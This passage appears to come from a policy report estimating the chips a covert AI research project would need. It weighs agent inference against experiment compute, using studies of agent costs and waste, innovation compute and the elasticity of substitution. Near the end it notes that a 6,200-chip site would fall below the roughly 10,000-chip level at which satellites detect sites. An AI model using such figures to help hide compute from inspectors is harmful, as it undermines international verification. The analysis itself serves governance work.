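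The token count should list output, new input and cached input separately. Bai and colleagues found that input drove the cost of coding agents. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output was 2.7% of tokens but 51% of the cost. An analyst with only the total token count couldn't tell which pattern applied to a lab's research.

Smékal's experiment also shows that a single run on a new task can make a cost estimate much more accurate. Smékal ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five software tasks, with 12 descriptions of each task and three levels of thinking effort. The prediction method used four tasks to estimate how costs vary with the description and effort level, then predicted the cost of the fifth. The median error was 161% without any run on the fifth task, 36% after one run costing 11 cents, and 25% after ten runs.

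Most of the benefit came from the first run because the other tasks had already shown which settings used the most tokens, but not how many tokens the new task would use overall. The same is probably true of research, so even a small sample of real projects could replace much of the guesswork about tokens. However, five software tasks, four of which the model solved at least 98% of the time, are weak evidence about how large that sample would need to be.

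The answer also depends heavily on the effort setting. In Smékal's runs, the average cost rose from $0.12 at low effort to $0.56 at maximum. The operator of a covert project knows which setting it uses and can measure the result on one server. An inspector knows neither the setting nor the result, so even excellent data from a frontier lab would leave some uncertainty about a covert project.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues describe researcher headcount and the distribution of computing power across activities as relatively straightforward for labs to report. If a lab reported how many chips run its research agents, dividing that number by headcount would give chips per researcher without estimates of tokens, model size or serving efficiency. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect such compute data confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals.

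Chips per researcher would still not measure how much work the agents do. To measure that, Chan and colleagues propose trials that compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI on the same research tasks. They rate the trials as moderately feasible because recruiting experts is expensive. The results for AI alone would be most relevant to a covert effort, especially if they included a list of the tasks that agents never completed. Governments could run such trials themselves with open-weight models and record the tokens and chip time used for each success.

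## The chips the agents' experiments need

The 3,100 chips in the central case run the agents but not their experiments, so a covert effort that matched a lab's labor could still fall behind the lab in research.

That argument depends on labs using many more chips for experiments than for agents, which the evidence supports fairly well. It also depends on agents being unable to make up for missing experiments by thinking more, which is much less certain.

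### What labs use their research chips for

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs and the rest to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of research compute spending.

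If OpenAI's share was the same a year later, about 810,000 of its 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development were used for something other than final training runs. That is 270 for each of 3,000 researchers, whereas the agents in the central case need about one chip per researcher. Some of the 270 produced synthetic data, but even if only a tenth ran experiments, each researcher would have had 27 chips for experiments.

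Agents probably use a small share of a lab's research chips. The earlier conversion of OpenAI's August spending gave 6,000 to 30,000 chips for 3,000 researchers, or 0.7% to 3.3% of 900,000 chips. But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't publish the share, but a 100-fold rise means it started below 1%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no data on how much of any lab's research budget goes to inference.

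The forecast behind *AI 2027* similarly gives experiments more compute than it gives the agents. Dean kept the agents' share of the leading company's compute at 6% throughout 2027 but raised the share for experiments from 14% to 35%, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. Dean reasoned that a larger share for agents would produce plenty of research labor but leave too few chips for experiments. The forecast therefore assumes that experiments are the constraint, and Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

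### Agents that wait for their experiments

A record of real agents at work is better evidence. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and 104 hours to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model with 4 billion parameters, through post-training. This later stage of training teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. The agents chose the data, wrote training programs and decided what to try next. They got no research advice from people and could not use a stronger model as a teacher.

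The model's average score on six tasks rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version that Qwen's developers post-trained. On a second set of tasks that the agents did not know about, the model scored 48.2 and the developers' version scored 47.9.

The agents spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. A typical agent turn took 4 seconds, while a typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours. Because each agent could run several jobs at once, GPUs spent less than 1% of their time idle waiting for an agent. More agents would have produced more ideas, but there would have been almost no free GPUs to test them on.

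The experiments' GPU time cost about $10,800, and the agents' inference cost $1,074, or 9% of the total. At the same hourly price, $1,074 would rent three GPUs for the whole campaign, while the experiments used 32. If serving the agents cost only a fifth of the API price, the four agents together needed less than one GPU.

Larger experiments would increase this imbalance, since a 4-billion-parameter model takes little compute to train. But more thinking might still have helped, despite the long waits. The agents generated no tokens while they waited, and in TasteVal, extra thinking during experiments may have reduced the number of experiments a model needed. Zhou and colleagues also found that all four agents settled on the same public data within an hour and tested few alternatives. The last six points or so of improvement cost about $8,000, and a more varied search might have achieved them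 for less.

### Busy chips and useful chips

Agents could also get more from their chips by choosing experiments better. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this, using simulated GPUs that replay the timing and results of real training runs. Across eight models, only 52% of GPU time went to work the answer required. Another 22% went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%.

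In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, met a stated standard. Eight failed within their first half hour of training. A careful engineer would have stopped those runs and finished in 4 hours, but the agent completed all 50 available runs, which took 19 hours on four GPUs. Its answer was correct, and the GPUs were busy 93% of the time. The tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520.

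Telling agents to keep every GPU busy did not solve the problem, and the share of unnecessary work rose from 21% to 26%. Making the agent plan which results would make other runs unnecessary, and then having ordinary software stop those runs, removed more than 80% of the extra time across five models. For four of them, a run cost less than $15 in tokens and saved up to 57 GPU-hours, worth about $390 at the prices used for the $520 figure.

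Here a little more labor replaced a lot of compute, but such savings have a limit. If 52% of GPU time is useful, eliminating all waste would let 1,000 chips do the work that took about 1,900 before. Pakhomov and colleagues chose their nine tasks for their persistent waste, so the gain in research could be smaller.

People also waste compute, so careful agents might use chips better than a lab's staff. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a production cluster in which successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after coming within 0.1% of their best result.

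### How much compute a new idea takes

Many important ideas needed little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it added up the operations behind the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight older GPUs. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could repeat that work in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training. Several of these perform an existing calculation more efficiently, so researchers can show mathematically that the result won't change. Testing them briefly may still take many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training data and parameters among chips,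 used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then found that a cap of eight H100s would have prevented only about half of the innovations, as would limiting operations to the number used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The true share may be lower, because researchers could have used their compute more carefully or run fewer chips for longer. A group with the 16 chips allowed under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues could therefore have developed many of the methods in today's models.

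The counts leave out a lot of work, however. They cover published experiments but not the more numerous failed ones, which a lab also has to pay for. They often omit the later tests that showed an idea still worked in larger models. They can help us judge whether a group could have developed one particular idea, but not how many ideas it could have tested in a year.

New ideas are also taking more computation to develop. Among innovations that needed substantial training, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Those operations would take 29 days on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

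Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the innovations that most improve large models' abilities also take the most compute to find and confirm. If so, a compute limit that allows half of all innovations could still prevent much more than half of the progress.

### Can labor replace experiments?

The case for replacement is strongest where agents can check an improvement with little compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making inference efficient than with designing new model architectures, which take more compute to evaluate. But gains from efficient code are limited. A program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most double its speed. And if two necessary processes each account for half the compute, eliminating the compute for one only halves the total.

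Small experiments could help with architectures too, if their results predict how large models behave. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and might get better at it, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works in frontier models. Josephson calls this a central disagreement in the debate over whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

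A covert effort could also run fewer experiments by copying others' results. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to learn from the leaders' results and skip some of their exploration. The evidence for this is weak, because MiniMax's larger share for final training runs fits the idea but Z.ai's share doesn't. Copying helps less once the effort has caught up with what others have published.

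Economists describe this kind of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It measures how readily a producer can replace one input with another. In a standard model, research effort depends on experiment compute K and labor L:

research effort = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

γ (gamma) sets the relative weight of compute. If σ is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however much labor there is. At exactly 1, the formula takes a different form, and with equal weights effort is the square root of K × L, as in Cotra's estimate.

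Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during that time. If labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. This method gave an estimate of 2.58. With that value and equal weights at the start, ten times as much labor would raise research effort 4.6-fold with no extra compute.

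The result reversed when they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages, even as each operation got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, ten times as much labor adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

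Neither estimate is reliable. The data cover only 27 combinations of company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. That estimate also leaves out any improvement in how well agents can extrapolate from small experiments, which would let labor replace compute.

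OpenAI's survey gives a rough indication of the weights, but not of σ. The median answers suggest that losing 40% of a team's headcount is as bad as losing 30% of its compute. If so, compute has a weight of about 0.59 and labor 0.41 when σ is 1. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable approximation, at least for small changes at a lab that already has many chips.

A lab could collect better evidence fairly easily. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labor to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also argue that experiments are the best way to improve a debate that rests on weak data.

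### Dividing 1,000 chips

Suppose a covert effort has 1,000 chips and needs 1.03 chips to run each researcher-equivalent, as in the central case. It could keep half of the chips for experiments, or 90%, which is close to the division of costs in Athanor.

| | 10% agents, 90% experiments | 50% agents, 50% experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for agents | 100 | 500 |
| Researcher-equivalents | 97 | 484 |
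| Chips for experiments | 900 | 500 |
| Experiment chips per researcher-equivalent | 9.3 | 1.03 |

In the low case, the 10:90 split supports about 3,200 researcher-equivalents with 0.28 experiment chips each. In the high case, it supports only about six, with 162 chips each. Both ratios are below the 270 chips per researcher estimated for OpenAI. Agents that need fewer inference chips would lower the ratio further, because the same hardware would support more of them.

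Which split is better depends on σ. With equal weights and a baseline lab of 3,000 researchers and 810,000 chips for experiments, the 50:50 split produces 4.3 times as much research effort as the 10:90 split if σ is 2.58, and 1.7 times as much if σ is 1. If σ is zero, the 50:50 split produces 56% as much, because it has too few chips to run experiments for all its agents.

A project with all 3,000 researcher-equivalents would need 6,200 chips under the 50:50 rule and 31,000 under the 10:90 rule. The next table compares its estimated research effort with the lab's.

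| Elasticity σ | 6,200 chips, half for experiments | 31,000 chips, 90% for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 34% | 39% |
| 1 | 6% | 19% |
| 0 | 0.4% | 3% |

These percentages extrapolate the model far beyond its data, and they count all 810,000 of the lab's chips as experiment compute. They would be higher if much of that hardware produced synthetic data, or if the lab wasted more of its compute than the covert effort did. An effort that aimed to improve a smaller model could also run its most important tests on fewer chips. Even so, a covert effort that matched the lab's labor would fall far short of its research at all of these elasticities.

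The split also affects how easily inspectors could find the site. Satellites become reliable at detecting sites at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 6,200 chips would be below that threshold, while one with 31,000 would be well above it.
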